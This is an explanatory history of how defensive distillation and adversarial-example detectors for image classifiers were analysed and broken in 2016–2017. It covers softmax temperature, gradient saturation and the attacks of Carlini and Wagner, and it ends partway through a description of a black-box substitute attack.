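# How defensive distillation and ten adversarial-example detectors were broken, 2016–2017

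## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and what an attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier labels wrongly even though it is very similar to a natural one. In photographs, the change can be too faint for a person to see. For example, a network that recognizes a vehicle in one picture may label an almost identical picture an ostrich. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers proposed many ways to protect image classifiers. Defensive distillation retrained the network so that the attacks known at the time almost always failed. Other defenses added a detector, a test meant to flag altered images so that the system could reject them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, broke defensive distillation in 2016 and ten detectors in 2017. Both times, they expressed the attacker's goal as a formula and used a standard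 optimization algorithm to search for an image that satisfied it.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a grayscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a label. The classifiers in this history are mostly neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the weights), adds more numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

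The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logits for an image x are written Z(x) and can take any value, including negative ones. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, written F(x), by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The label, C(x), is the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e to each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, so 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities. Wider gaps push the top probability towards 1. With logits of 10, 5 and 0, the cat's probability is 0.993, and raising its logit from 10 to 11 adds only 0.004.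 Dividing the logits by a number above 1, called the temperature, before the softmax makes the probabilities more even, and defensive distillation depends on this.

Attacks also need the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how fast an output changes as each of several numbers changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which has one slope per pixel. A positive slope means that brightening the pixel raises the output, and a large slope means that a small change in the pixel changes the output a lot. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, trained a network with two inputs to compute the logical AND, so that after rounding its output should be 1 only when both inputs round to 1. With the first input at 1, moving the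 second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95, although the second input still rounds to 0 and the correct output is still 0. The average slope over that stretch is about 14, while near an input of 0 the function is almost flat.

Nearly all the experiments use two collections of images. MNIST holds 70,000 grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 color pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify. The networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) correctly labeled 99.4% of MNIST test images and 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images. The best methods at the time reached about 95% on CIFAR-10.

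### Two discoveries of the same weakness

Two groups found adversarial examples for neural networks at about the same time, from different starting points. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. To understand what networks learn, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. The changes they found were nearly invisible. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), the group had expected visible changes to the background or the object's shape.

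Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to fool the classifier. In one MNIST test, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Chosen changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

The other group came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested whether a criminal could get a malicious PDF file past a learned filter. Following the gradient, they almost always fooled a linear classifier by adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file. They also altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7. Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin with neural networks, because spam researchers had fooled linear filters with a few well-chosen words as early as 2004.

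An untargeted attack looks for an image x′ close to x that gets any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label t, so that C(x′) = t. A targeted attack is harder because the nearest wrong label may not be t.

Researchers have not agreed on why such images exist. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed them to linearity. A single linear unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of n pixels by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels and weights averaging 0.1 in size, changing each pixel by 0.1, a tenth of its range, increases the sum by 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

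That arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier, but it is less clear whether it explains adversarial examples in deep networks. Carlini and Wagner wrote in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the linear account appeared to be true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network behaves between an image and its adversarial counterpart and found that the path crosses many separate linear pieces, so the network is not linear over the distance the explanation needs. Attacks based on the linear account still work.

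### Measuring distortion

"Close" needs a number. Three measures of distortion are in common use, and each takes the list of pixel changes and boils it down differently:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed at all.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square the changes, add them and take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel.

If a four-pixel image changes from 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the differences are 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0. L0 is 2, because two pixels changed. L2 is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5. L-infinity is 0.4.

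The measures can rank two changes to an image in opposite orders. Switching a single MNIST pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity of 0.1, but an L2 of 2.8 and an L0 of 784. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. They used all three in 2016 because earlier work had, and chose L2 for testing the detectors a year later.

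### The attacks available by early 2016

**L-BFGS.** Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem directly: of all valid images that the network labels t, find the one nearest to x. For a neural network that is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimized a sum instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, t)

Here r is the change to the image, the loss is low when the network gives label t a high probability, and c sets how heavily distortion is penalized. The attack used a general-purpose optimizer called L-BFGS to minimize this objective while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, and searched over c for the smallest change that worked. The method is designed to keep the altered image close to the original, and it is slow.

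**FGSM.** Goodfellow and colleagues wanted adversarial examples cheap enough to mix into a network's training data, which L-BFGS could not supply. Their fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient of the training loss once, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the same amount:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

FGSM takes a single step and does no search. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. Changing every pixel by a quarter of its full range is a large change, though people can still read the digits. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was built for speed and does not try to find the smallest change. Its failure against a network is therefore weak evidence that no close adversarial example exists.

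The **Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA)**, from Papernot and colleagues' 2015 paper, targets a chosen label while keeping L0 small. It finds the pair of pixels that, when brightened together, most raises the output for the target class while lowering the others, and sets both to their maximum. It then recomputes the slopes and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit on altered pixels. On MNIST it reached the chosen label in 97.1% of attempts, and a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Each took less than a second.

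Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed *DeepFool* to measure accurately how far an image lies from the nearest wrong label. The attack is untargeted and keeps the L2 size of the change small. It treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, takes that step, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also timed the methods on an MNIST network. DeepFool needed 110 milliseconds per image, FGSM 20 milliseconds and L-BFGS more than 4 seconds. The average L2 change, as a share of the image's L2 length, was 0.20 for DeepFool, 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for FGSM. FGSM's change was five times DeepFool's, which is a large gap even though measuring in L2 puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it changes every pixel.

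All four attacks follow an input gradient, so they stall where the function is flat. Biggio and colleagues encountered this problem in 2013. Neural networks seemed much more resistant to their PDF attack than other classifiers, because the output was so flat around many malicious files that the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that moved each file towards known harmless ones, many more files evaded detection. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack returned to the slow optimization approach of L-BFGS, with a different loss.

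### Transfer

An attacker does not always have the network he wants to fool. He may not need it, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that one made for one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Minimal adversarial examples made for one network fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. The rate for random noise of the same size was about 2.5%. When they enlarged the changes by roughly 40% on average, the two adversarial rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise still had almost no effect.

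Transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Adversarial examples transfer partly because models trained on similar data end up similar. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of two simple classifiers that were trained on separate sets of digits to tell 3s from 7s and ended up with much the same weights.

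Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, describe how to exploit transferability. The attacker trains a substitute model, creates adversarial examples that fool it, and sends them to the target. If he can query the target, he can use its answers as training labels, which makes the substitute behave more like the target.

### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner sort attackers by what they know about the defense. Their definitions, from the 2017 paper on detectors, are these:

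| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | The unprotected classifier, but not that a detector exists | Attack the classifier and ignore the detector |
| Limited knowledge | The type of defense and how its designers trained it, but not its trained parameters or exact training data | Train a substitute on similar data, attack it and rely on transfer |
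| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the detector's parameters | Attack the classifier and the detector together |

"Zero knowledge" means different things in different papers. Biggio and Roli use it for an attacker who lacks the classifier and learns about it mainly by sending queries, which many researchers call the "black box" case. Carlini and Wagner use it for an attacker who has the whole classifier but does not know about the detector. Their limited-knowledge attacker also has the classifier when it is separate from the detector, because they want to measure how much security the detector adds.

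The three kinds of attacker are harder to resist the more they know, because an attacker can always ignore part of what he knows. If images made without knowledge of the detector get past it, better-informed attackers can use the same images, so resisting the zero-knowledge attacker is the minimum for a defense. Resisting the perfect-knowledge attacker is the most demanding test, because a defense that stops someone who knows every parameter should also stop attackers who know less.

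Missing knowledge sometimes hinders an attacker only a little. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues gave the limited-knowledge attacker 100 files to train a substitute classifier, a fifth of the number used to train the real one. With the basic gradient attack, this attacker succeeded only slightly less often than one who knew everything.

### Correct the label or refuse the image

Papernot and colleagues ended their 2015 paper by outlining two kinds of defense. One makes the classifier more robust, so that it gives the altered image its correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this by adding FGSM examples to the training data, which cut a network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this improvement with the same fast attack they had used in training. Defensive distillation also tries to make the classifier more robust.

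The other kind detects the altered image and rejects it. This seems easier, since a detector only has to flag an altered image, not identify what it shows. Papernot and colleagues had noticed that neighboring pixels always differed more in their adversarial digits than in natural ones, which might help with detection, but they had no reason to assume this would hold in other settings. By 2017, no defense could label adversarial examples correctly, and many researchers had turned to detection.

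A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of natural images that it flags by mistake. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every image catches every attack. Carlini and Wagner found that one approach could catch 70% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 only by also flagging 40% of natural ones.

When a detector is added, the attacker needs a single image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

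## How defensive distillation worked and why it seemed secure

Defensive distillation grew out of a method designed to reduce computation, not to improve security. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The most accurate systems were often very large networks, or ensembles that average the answers of several networks, and both required too much computation to serve many users. Distillation trains a small network to imitate the large system, and afterwards only the small network has to run.

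### Distillation as compression

An ordinary training label, called a hard label, names only the correct class. The probabilities from a trained network also show which classes resemble each other. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier assigns a very low probability to "garbage truck", but one many times higher than it assigns to "carrot". Training the small network on these probabilities, called soft labels, passes this information on to it.

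The trouble is that the informative numbers are tiny. A network might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Numbers so close to zero have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

Fᵢ = e^(Zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(Zⱼ/T) over all classes j)

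At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and logits of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At T = 5 the same logits give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at T = 100 they give 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The order of the classes is the same at every temperature. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature until the large network's probabilities were soft enough, trained the small network at that temperature, and set T back to 1 when using it.

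Distillation worked well on the 10,000 MNIST test images. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. In another test, the small network's training images included no 3s. With a single number corrected, the network's bias against the missing class, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

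### The defense, step by step

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the soft labels and the temperature and gave up the compression. Both of their networks have the same layers and the same size. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
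2. Run it on every training image, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the same images, using those probabilities as labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network, called the distilled network, at temperature 1.

Defensive distillation requires training twice, but the finished network has the same design as an undefended one and runs just as fast. The defender also doesn't have to generate adversarial examples for training. Papernot and McDaniel still considered this the method's most appealing feature in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). A network trained on FGSM examples may learn to resist only FGSM, whereas distillation does not depend on any particular attack.

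Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, concede that training one network to copy another of the same design may seem counterintuitive. They explain that the second network was meant to be safer because it learns from different labels. The first network learns that a picture is 100% dog and the second that it is, say, 95% dog, which should make the second network's responses smoother.

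### The argument from soft labels

Papernot and colleagues gave two arguments for the defense, the first of which concerns training. With hard labels, the training loss for an image is −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, however ambiguous the image. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, a hard label pushes the network towards complete certainty that it is a 7, while a soft label of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1 teaches it that the two digits look alike. Carlini and Wagner describe the hope that soft labels might remove adversarial examples if these lie in "blind spots" that a network acquires by overfitting its training data.

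Papernot and colleagues point out a gap in this argument themselves. The loss in step 3 is lowest when the second network's probabilities equal the first's, so ideal training would produce a copy of the first network, with the same adversarial examples. They reply that real training never reaches this ideal, and that the second network did behave better under attack in their experiments. But the argument gives no reason to expect imperfect training to make the second network harder to attack.

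They also appeal to learning theory. A training method generalizes well if it fits its data and if replacing one training example barely changes the result, and they argue that distillation at a suitable temperature meets both conditions. They acknowledge that this does not prove that a distilled network generalizes better than an ordinary one. Even a proof would have covered only new images drawn from the same source as the training data, not images chosen by an attacker.

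### The argument from gradients

The second argument has three premises.

Most attacks of the time exploited large gradients. Where a small change to a pixel changes the output a lot, an attacker needs only small changes, so a defender had reason to make the gradients small around natural images. But a gradient describes only how the output changes immediately around an image, and an adversarial example can lie further away, beyond the region where the gradients are small. In setting out what a good defense must do, Papernot and colleagues themselves warn that limiting a network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes does not solve the problem, because it constrains the network only very near the training examples.

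**Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients.** The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every class probability with respect to every pixel. Differentiating the softmax formula gives, for class i and one pixel,

slope of Fᵢ = (Fᵢ / T) · sum over all classes j of Fⱼ · (slope of Zᵢ − slope of Zⱼ)

The T in the denominator makes the slope smaller, and T also appears inside each probability. Papernot and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature reduces the size of every entry in the Jacobian if the logits stay fixed.

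If a pixel in the cat, dog and truck classifier raises the cat's logit one for one and leaves the others alone, the cat's probability F changes with that pixel at a slope of F(1 − F)/T. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the slope falls from 0.22 at T = 1 to 0.0022 at T = 100, as the premise requires. But with logits of 10, 5 and 0, it rises from 0.007 at T = 1 to 0.045 at T = 5, before falling to 0.002 at T = 100. This network is so confident at T = 1 that its softmax is already nearly flat, and raising the temperature slightly makes it steeper. So the premise fails for confident networks at moderate temperatures. It also assumes fixed logits, and training can change them.

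The whole argument depends on the reduction in sensitivity surviving the return to temperature 1, because the finished network runs at T = 1, where dividing by T has no effect. Papernot and colleagues reason that the low sensitivity is "encoded in the weights during training", and that resetting the temperature leaves the weights unchanged and only sharpens the probabilities, without reordering the classes. They call this an intuition, say that it matches their experiments, and add that "further formal analysis is needed".

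The case for the defense therefore rested on the experiments.

### The original tests

Papernot and colleagues trained a nine-layer network for each dataset, with and without distillation. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get every image classified as each of the nine wrong classes, which made 900 targeted attacks per network. They used JSMA and computed its gradients from the softmax probabilities, although the original version had used the logits.

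The attack failed if it needed to change more than 112 values. Papernot and colleagues took that limit from an experiment in their earlier paper on JSMA, in which volunteers still named 90% of altered digits correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784) had changed. Beyond that point, the figure dropped to 71%. The researchers kept the same limit for CIFAR-10, although 112 is only 3.6% of a color image's 3,072 values and the volunteers had seen only digits.

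Without distillation, the attack reached its target in 95.89% of attempts on MNIST and 87.89% on CIFAR-10. With distillation at T = 100, it succeeded in 0.45% of attempts on MNIST, or about four in 900, and 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

| Distillation temperature | JSMA success on MNIST | JSMA success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 82.2% | 87.7% |
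| 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 47.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5.1% |

The curve flattens at about T = 20 for MNIST and T = 40 for CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the limit on how even the probabilities can become. With ten classes, the highest probability cannot fall below 0.1, and the CIFAR-10 network's already averaged 0.11 at T = 40, so a higher temperature could not soften the labels much further.

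The networks trained at T = 1 went through the full procedure and learned from another network's probabilities, yet they were almost as easy to attack as undefended ones, so soft labels alone gave very little protection. Papernot and colleagues also tried cruder soft labels, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for each wrong class. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the protection came from information about which classes resemble each other, which the crude labels lack. This could be right, since at T = 1 that information is too faint to affect training much, but the results fit equally well with the high temperature having changed the network in some other way.

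Gradient measurements made the defense seem secure. Papernot and colleagues computed the average gradient size for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was above 0.001 for 4,763 images on the undefended network and for 172 on the network distilled at T = 100. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images on the undefended network and for 7,908 on the distilled one. They reported that distillation reduced gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰ and took this as evidence that the distilled network was smoother.

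The theory cannot explain a 10³⁰-fold reduction in slope. Dividing by T makes a slope only about a hundred times smaller at T = 100, and the finished network does not divide by T. Carlini and Wagner later traced the reduction to logits so large that the softmax went flat.

Distillation at a higher temperature also made the CIFAR-10 network more confident. Papernot and colleagues averaged the probability it gave to the correct class, counting each wrong answer as zero, and found that this average rose from 72% at T = 1 to 81% at T = 20. The distilled network labeled 81.39% of the images correctly, so it must have been almost completely certain about nearly every image it got right. They counted the extra confidence as an advantage, even though the first argument for soft labels was that they would prevent overconfidence.

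The defense had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, MNIST accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05%, and CIFAR-10 accuracy rose slightly from 80.95%. No temperature lowered accuracy on either dataset by more than 1.37 percentage points.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness, which they defined as the smallest change that alters an image's label, averaged over the test images. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at T = 20, close to the point where people start to misread the digits. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% of the input values to 2.56% at T = 50. However, they measured the smallest change that JSMA found, which may be larger than the smallest that exists. An attack can only set an upper limit on robustness, as Carlini and Wagner point out, and the limit means little if the attack often fails.

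### Other attacks and attackers who adapt

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that one attack was a narrow test. They wrote in their discussion section that the defense "could still be vulnerable to other attacks", and named L-BFGS, FGSM and genetic algorithms (which search by random variation and selection). They thought distillation would probably help against these too.

Papernot and McDaniel soon tested the defense against FGSM in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), using all 10,000 MNIST test images with ε at 0.3. The attack fooled the undefended network 88.03% of the time and the network distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time. The defense had now worked against two attacks that alter images in very different ways. In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* still listed defensive distillation and training on adversarial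 examples as the only two methods that had provided a significant defense, though OpenAI warned that an attacker with more computing power could easily break both.

In the discussion section, Papernot and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defense. They wrote that "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack", and that distillation would therefore not start an arms race. They reasoned that the existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any network. If that were true, the failure of those attacks would be good evidence that adversarial examples close to the original inputs had become rare.

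The attacks used to test defensive distillation did not search thoroughly for adversarial examples. FGSM does not search at all, and Papernot and colleagues described JSMA as a heuristic search without backtracking, which never reconsiders a choice. In a short reply, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argued that stopping a sub-optimal attack does not imply stopping others, and that a defender who sees an attack fail should find out why.

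## Why existing attacks failed on distilled networks and how a small change restored them

Existing attacks failed on distilled networks mainly because of rounding. Training at a high temperature makes a network's logits so large that most of the gradients an attacker needs round to exactly zero. The network still has adversarial examples, and an attacker can find them by shrinking the logits before computing the gradients.

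### How a high temperature saturates the softmax

Training lowers the loss by bringing the network's probabilities close to the labels. Suppose an undefended two-class network learns a gap of 5 between its logits for some image, which gives the leading class a probability of 0.993. At temperature 100, the softmax first divides the logits by 100, so the same gap shrinks to 0.05 and the probabilities are almost even, at 0.51 and 0.49. Training then pushes the logits apart until the gap is about 500, which brings the probability back to 0.993. Carlini and Wagner therefore expected a network trained at temperature T to learn logits about T times larger than usual.

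Their measurements on MNIST roughly agree. The L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 on an undistilled network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100, or 83 times as much. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found logits roughly 15 times larger at T = 30, so the factor can be well below T.

The finished network runs at temperature 1, so the gap of 500 is not divided down. The losing class gets a probability of about e^(−500), or 10⁻²¹⁷. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot hold a positive value smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the losing probability as 0 and the winning one as 1. The softmax is now saturated, so moderate changes in the logits no longer change its output.

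The gradient disappears for the same reason. With two classes, the slope of the winning probability F with respect to a pixel is F(1 − F) times the difference between the slopes of the two logits. At a gap of 5, F(1 − F) is 0.0066. At a gap of 500 it is about 10⁻²¹⁷, and although the larger logits also change about 100 times faster with each pixel, the product is far too small to store. The attacker gets a list of zeros, which does not show which pixels to change or in which direction. A gap of about 104 is already enough to round the losing probability to zero.

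Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 would not change the ranking of the classes, so every image would keep the same label. The network would therefore have the same adversarial examples at the same distances. This also explains how distillation could make the network nearly certain of its answers while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged.

Katzir and Elovici tested whether the soft labels matter. They trained a single network at a high temperature, without soft labels from a first network, and then set the temperature to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was as accurate and as resistant to attack as networks that had gone through the full procedure. The apparent protection therefore came from the temperature, not from the information about similar classes in the soft labels.

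### Lost gradients and misleading logits

L-BFGS and DeepFool failed on distilled networks because they relied on the slopes of the probabilities, and those slopes were almost always zero. The version of JSMA in the original tests of distillation also used the probabilities and failed for the same reason. When Carlini and Wagner replaced the usual loss in the L-BFGS attack with one computed from the logits, the attack no longer failed, which showed that the optimizer was not at fault.

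JSMA had first appeared in a version that uses the logits, where nothing rounds to zero. That version fails on distilled networks too, because of the way it scores pixels. For each pair of pixels it computes two numbers:

- α, the slope of the target class's logit, added up over the two pixels
- β, the slopes of all the other logits, added up in the same way

The attack considers only pairs of pixels with a positive α and a negative β, and picks the pair with the largest −α·β. The sum β counts every class equally, however unlikely. Suppose one class has a logit of −100, and changing a pixel would raise that logit by 15 and the target's by 10. The class's probability would stay practically zero, so the change would bring the image closer to the target label. But if the other logits stay the same, β is positive and the attack doesn't change the pixel.

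Carlini and Wagner find it surprising that this rule works even on undistilled networks. They argue that distillation makes the flaw much worse by making the logits T times larger. Larger logits cannot be the whole explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100, but their signs and the ranking of pairs by −α·β stay the same, so the attack would pick the same pixels. Distillation must also have changed the relative slopes of the different logits, perhaps by making the unlikely classes vary more than the likely ones.

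### The July 2016 attack

In their short paper of July 2016, Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA with three changes:

1. Divide the logits by T before the softmax, which gives softened probabilities F̂ = softmax(Z/T).
2. Compute the slopes of these probabilities instead of the slopes of the logits.
3. Score each pixel by α − β instead of −α·β, and change one pixel at a time instead of a pair.

Dividing by T undoes the growth of the logits. The gap of 500 returns to 5 and F̂(1 − F̂) to 0.0066, so the slopes are large enough to store. Taking the slopes of probabilities also solves the problem of irrelevant classes, because a class with a probability near zero contributes almost nothing. The attacker uses the softened probabilities only to choose pixels. Dividing by T never changes which class ranks first, so any image that the softened copy gives the target label gets that label from the real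 network too.

The new scoring rule is simpler than it looks. Written out, it picks the pixel with the largest value of

2 · (slope of F̂ₜ) − (sum of the slopes of F̂ⱼ over all classes j)

where t is the target class. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0 and the second term vanishes. The rule picks whichever pixel most raises the target's probability. When α and β come from probabilities, β equals −α, and the old product ranks the pixels in the same order. Carlini and Wagner report slightly better results with the new rule, but the division by T probably did nearly all the work. Searching single pixels instead of pairs made the attack hundreds of times cheaper without making it less successful.

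They tested the attack on MNIST, with the same nine-layer design and limit of 112 changed pixels as the original experiments. Their undistilled network was 99.4% accurate and their distilled one 99.1%. At T = 100, where JSMA had succeeded only 0.45% of the time, the modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. It also worked at the other temperatures they tried between 1 and 100.

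The same attack succeeded only 86% of the time on the undistilled network, where it changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison, which makes the distilled network look easier to attack, is "not an entirely fair" one, because they had modified the attack to succeed against distilled networks. The original JSMA had reached 97.1% with about 32 pixels on an undefended MNIST network, so the 86% rate is probably due more to the modified attack than to the network. The results do support their more modest conclusion that distillation made the network no more secure. The July paper covered only MNIST and changes measured in L0. Carlini and Wagner took up CIFAR-10 and the other measures of distortion a month later.

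### The reply, and a puzzle about FGSM

On July 19, 2016, days after Carlini and Wagner's attack appeared, Papernot and McDaniel published a three-page report that distillation cut FGSM's success rate to under 1.5%. This extended the original tests, which had used only JSMA, but it did not rebut Carlini and Wagner. The report doesn't cite their paper or test their attack, and FGSM depends on a gradient that saturation can reduce to zero.

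Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used FGSM to attack networks distilled at T = 50 on MNIST and on a similar collection of letters. Most of the resulting "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. FGSM changes each pixel by ε times the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel, so a pixel stays the same when its gradient is zero. The distilled networks had therefore mostly been classifying unaltered images. On images altered to fool other networks, they did no better than undefended networks and often did worse.

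A targeted version of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the correct one, did work on the distilled networks. Katzir and Elovici explain the difference with a short calculation. For any label, the slope of the training loss with respect to the logit of class i is

Pᵢ − yᵢ

where Pᵢ is the probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the label in question and 0 for every other class. On a saturated network the correct class has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0. With the correct label, every one of these slopes is 1 − 1 or 0 − 0, so nothing remains. With a wrong label as the target, the slope is 0 − 1 = −1 for the target's logit and 1 − 0 = 1 for the correct class's logit, so the gradient is as strong as it can be.

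Katzir and Elovici confirmed this on a network distilled at T = 30 that distinguished only two digits. Distillation blocked ordinary FGSM but not the targeted version. This surprised them, because with only two classes, avoiding one label means getting the other. By the formula, the two versions' gradients push every pixel in the same direction and differ only in size. FGSM ignores size, so both versions would produce the same image with exact arithmetic, and the difference must come entirely from rounding. Distillation therefore offers little protection even against untargeted attacks, because an attacker who will accept any wrong label can pick one and run the targeted version.

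This explains why FGSM failed at temperature 1, but FGSM still failed when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, as they had for JSMA. They wrote that they were "unable to explain this phenomenon."

The same kind of repair works on networks that saturate for other reasons. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, proposed training networks so that their internal units saturate, meaning that their outputs stay at the flat ends of their range. Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained such networks and examined their gradients. More than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were about 16 orders of magnitude smaller than on an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM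 left the image unchanged.

Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradient on a copy of the network whose units responded less steeply, and gave the resulting images to the original network. The original network's accuracy was 97.2% on natural images and 96.6% under ordinary FGSM, but it fell to 1.7% when FGSM used the copy's gradient. In a second kind of network, the softmax had saturated, as in distillation. They scaled down the last layer's output, which is very close to dividing the logits by T, and accuracy under FGSM dropped from 98.0% to 8.4%. They had no access to the original code, so they could not be certain that the networks in the original proposal failed for the same reason.

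If scaling down the logits makes FGSM work again on those networks, something besides saturation must have stopped it in Carlini and Wagner's test. Soft labels are one possible cause. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes how label smoothing, which replaces hard labels with slightly softer ones, can flatten a network's loss near its training images and so inflate its measured robustness. This would most affect an attack that takes a single step from a natural image, while one that recomputes the slopes after every change, as JSMA does, could move out of the flat region. But those experiments combined label smoothing with training on FGSM examples and did not involve distillation. FGSM is also weak when it has to reach a particular label. On Carlini and Wagner's undefended MNIST network, it reached a randomly chosen target only 42% of the time, even when they could use any step size.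 Both factors may have contributed, but there is no confirmed explanation for why FGSM failed after the logits were divided.

### Breaking distillation from outside

An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients altogether. Papernot, who had led the work on defensive distillation, was also the lead author of an attack that defeats it in this way. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the network's design nor its weights nor its training data, and who can only submit images and read the labels. The attacker uses the labels to train a substitute network:

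1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target network and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on the images and labels.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by taking a small step in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for its label, and add the new images to the set.
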